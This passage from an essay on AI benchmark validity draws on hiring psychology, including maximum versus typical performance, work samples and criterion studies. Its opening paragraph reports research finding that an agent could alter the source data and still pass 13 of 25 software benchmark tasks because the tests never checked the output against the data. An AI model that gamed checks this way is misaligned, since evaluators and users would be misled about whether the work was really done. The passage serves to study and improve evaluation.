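Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a task requires from what its score checks. They examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that an agent could alter the source data and still pass 13 of them. In one task, an agent has to upload a file that matches a list of users. Six tests check that the program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Hua and colleagues added a check that caught three altered versions that had passed all six tests. They did not measure how often agents make such changes.

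### What people can do and what they usually do

Ines would probably take more care over an hour-long hiring test than over her four-hundredth ticket of the year. Psychologists distinguish between *maximum performance* and *typical performance*. People show maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, try their best and have to keep it up only briefly. Typical performance is their average over a long period when nobody is paying special attention.

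In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' usual speed with their speed when they knew they were being measured. Checkout equipment recorded how fast the cashiers processed goods during ordinary shifts. In the observed test, they processed a standard set of groceries as well as they could. Cascio and Aguinis note that the two results correlated only slightly. A manager who used the test to find the fastest cashiers would have missed many of those who were fastest on ordinary shifts.

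Later studies put the average correlation between maximum and typical performance at about 0.42, after statistical corrections. That is still low for two measures of how well the same people do their jobs. This low correlation may help explain why selection methods seldom correlate above 0.50 with job performance, because applicants do their best on tests and supervisors then rate them on months of ordinary work.

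Motivation seems to be a large part of the explanation. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The task was tedious enough that eight others gave up. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students put in more effort, and their performance was less closely related to differences in effort and more closely related to differences in knowledge and skill.

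Studies outside the laboratory have found similar results. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork, once for typical conditions and once for a five-day period of maximum performance. Ability predicted both, but motivation predicted only typical teamwork. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) found that mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees. Field evidence is still limited, however, and Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's complaint that few field studies measure both kinds of performance in the same way and at the same time.

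AI models show a similar gap, mostly because the setup differs between a test and ordinary use, not because they tire. An evaluator may give the model careful instructions, good tools, a high token limit and several attempts, while a user may type one sentence and accept the first answer. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

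A person's maximum is also easier to determine than a model's, because Ines can only concentrate so hard. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude, with each multiplication of the budget adding a similar amount. If an agent solves 30% of tasks with a million tokens and gains 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase, it will solve 45% with ten million and 60% with a hundred million. Its maximum then depends on how many tokens the evaluator is willing to allow.

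As with the choice of scaffold, the figure an evaluator needs depends on the decision it will inform. An evaluator studying criminal misuse needs to know the model's maximum performance, while a company that plans to give the model to 2,000 office workers needs to know how it performs with their prompts and budget. METR's maintainers saw something closer to ordinary unattended use.

### Paid projects as a work sample

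A work sample makes a test more like the job by having candidates do part of the work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents, using 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its result to be at least as good as a human professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

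This increase is too large to be sampling error, because the margin of error with 240 projects is about six points either way. It also means much more than a similar rise on short exam questions would, since the agents had to deliver complete projects of the kind people pay for.

Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, so its 41.3% on the index is closer to maximum than to typical performance. The index also leaves out exchanges with a real client, who can answer questions halfway through and ask for changes at the end. These might help an agent or expose its weaknesses. Nor does the index count the time a client would spend finding the four or so acceptable projects in every ten, which could determine whether the agent saves any money.

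Among people, work samples are one of the better predictors of job performance, but the revised estimate of their validity is only 0.33. Their validity could be higher for AI agents, whose performance doesn't suffer from personal troubles or loss of interest, but finding out requires comparing agents' work-sample scores with their results in actual use.

### Whether benchmark scores predict useful work

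Few studies directly check inferred skill against performance at work. METR's study comes close by comparing five models' benchmark scores with the decisions of maintainers, who would be responsible for the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' decisions makes that slowdown slightly less surprising, though it can't show that the gap caused the slowdown.

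ChatBench, a study described by Peh and colleagues, found that an AI's accuracy alone does not predict how accurate a person will be when working with it. Users may ask a worse question than the one in the benchmark, or overrule a correct answer. A company that buys the most accurate model for its staff may therefore not get the most accurate work.

Research on recruitment software also lacks a check against job performance. Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 systems and studies and concluded that a better score on a company's past records is evidence about that prediction task but does not prove better hiring or job performance. These records, like the clicks and messages in LinkedIn's tests, often show whom recruiters preferred rather than who did the job well.

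A proper criterion study would be easier with models than with people. A company could record the benchmark scores of 20 models, give each model the same 200 jobs as they came in, and have reviewers decide whether to accept the work without knowing which model did it. Because the company could include low-scoring models, it could avoid range restriction. An employer can't do this with applicants, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. The company could also have two reviewers judge some of the same work and measure how often they agree.

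The main obstacles are cost and speed. Reviewing 4,000 pieces of work takes many hours of skilled people's time, and several of the models will be out of date by the time the reviewers finish. What the company learns about the benchmark may still apply to the next generation of models, but it would need to check.

### A score can be valid for one use and not another

A cognitive ability test can guide some decisions much better than others. Its correlation with overall job performance may be only 0.23, but Sackett and colleagues still consider it the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training. However, nobody has yet rechecked the training figures for the same overcorrection. An air force choosing trainee pilots may have good reason to use the test, but a shop hiring experienced sales staff has much less.

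Employers may also consider how a test affects the diversity of their workforce. Cognitive ability tests show the largest average difference between white and Black applicants of all the methods that Sackett and colleagues compared. Dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods reduces their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 by the older figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 by the newer ones. The newer figures give employers reason to think that dropping the test to increase diversity would lower performance much less than the older figures suggested.

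All this fits Messick's and Kane's view that evidence has to support a particular interpretation and use of a score. But if a score is used for prediction, people may not need to know what it measures. Peh and colleagues recall that early testers regarded a test as valid for whatever it predicted. On that view, a manager who wants to know who will do well next year doesn't need to know whether a test measures "debugging", "reasoning" or some mixture of the two.

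The hiring evidence gives this view some support. The methods at the top of Sackett and colleagues' list mostly sample the job itself or knowledge of it, while tests of general traits tend to do worse. Questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds support the view more clearly. Test designers can give points for experiences that theory suggests matter, or for whichever answers went with good performance in the past. The second approach has an average validity of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the first.

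An evaluator could build an AI benchmark in the same way, by keeping the tasks that best predicted which past models did useful work. With few models to compare, the evaluator could easily keep tasks that matched usefulness only by chance. Among 500 candidate tasks tested on 20 models, about 25 would correlate above 0.38 with usefulness even if none had any real connection with it. The evaluator would have to test the chosen tasks on new models before relying on them.

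Pure prediction also gives little guidance when conditions change. Suppose a background questionnaire gives points to programmers who once ran a website, and those points predicted performance well when most of the work was building websites. If the company switches to reviewing AI-written code, the old correlation can't show whether the points still predict performance, but someone who knows why they used to can at least make a reasonable guess.

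Some outcomes are also too harmful to wait for. A company can try a model's repairs to see whether they are useful, but a government can't validate a test of dangerous biological knowledge by counting the attacks that follow. It has to argue from what the test measures to what someone could do with that knowledge, and for that it needs a defensible account of the capability the score reflects.
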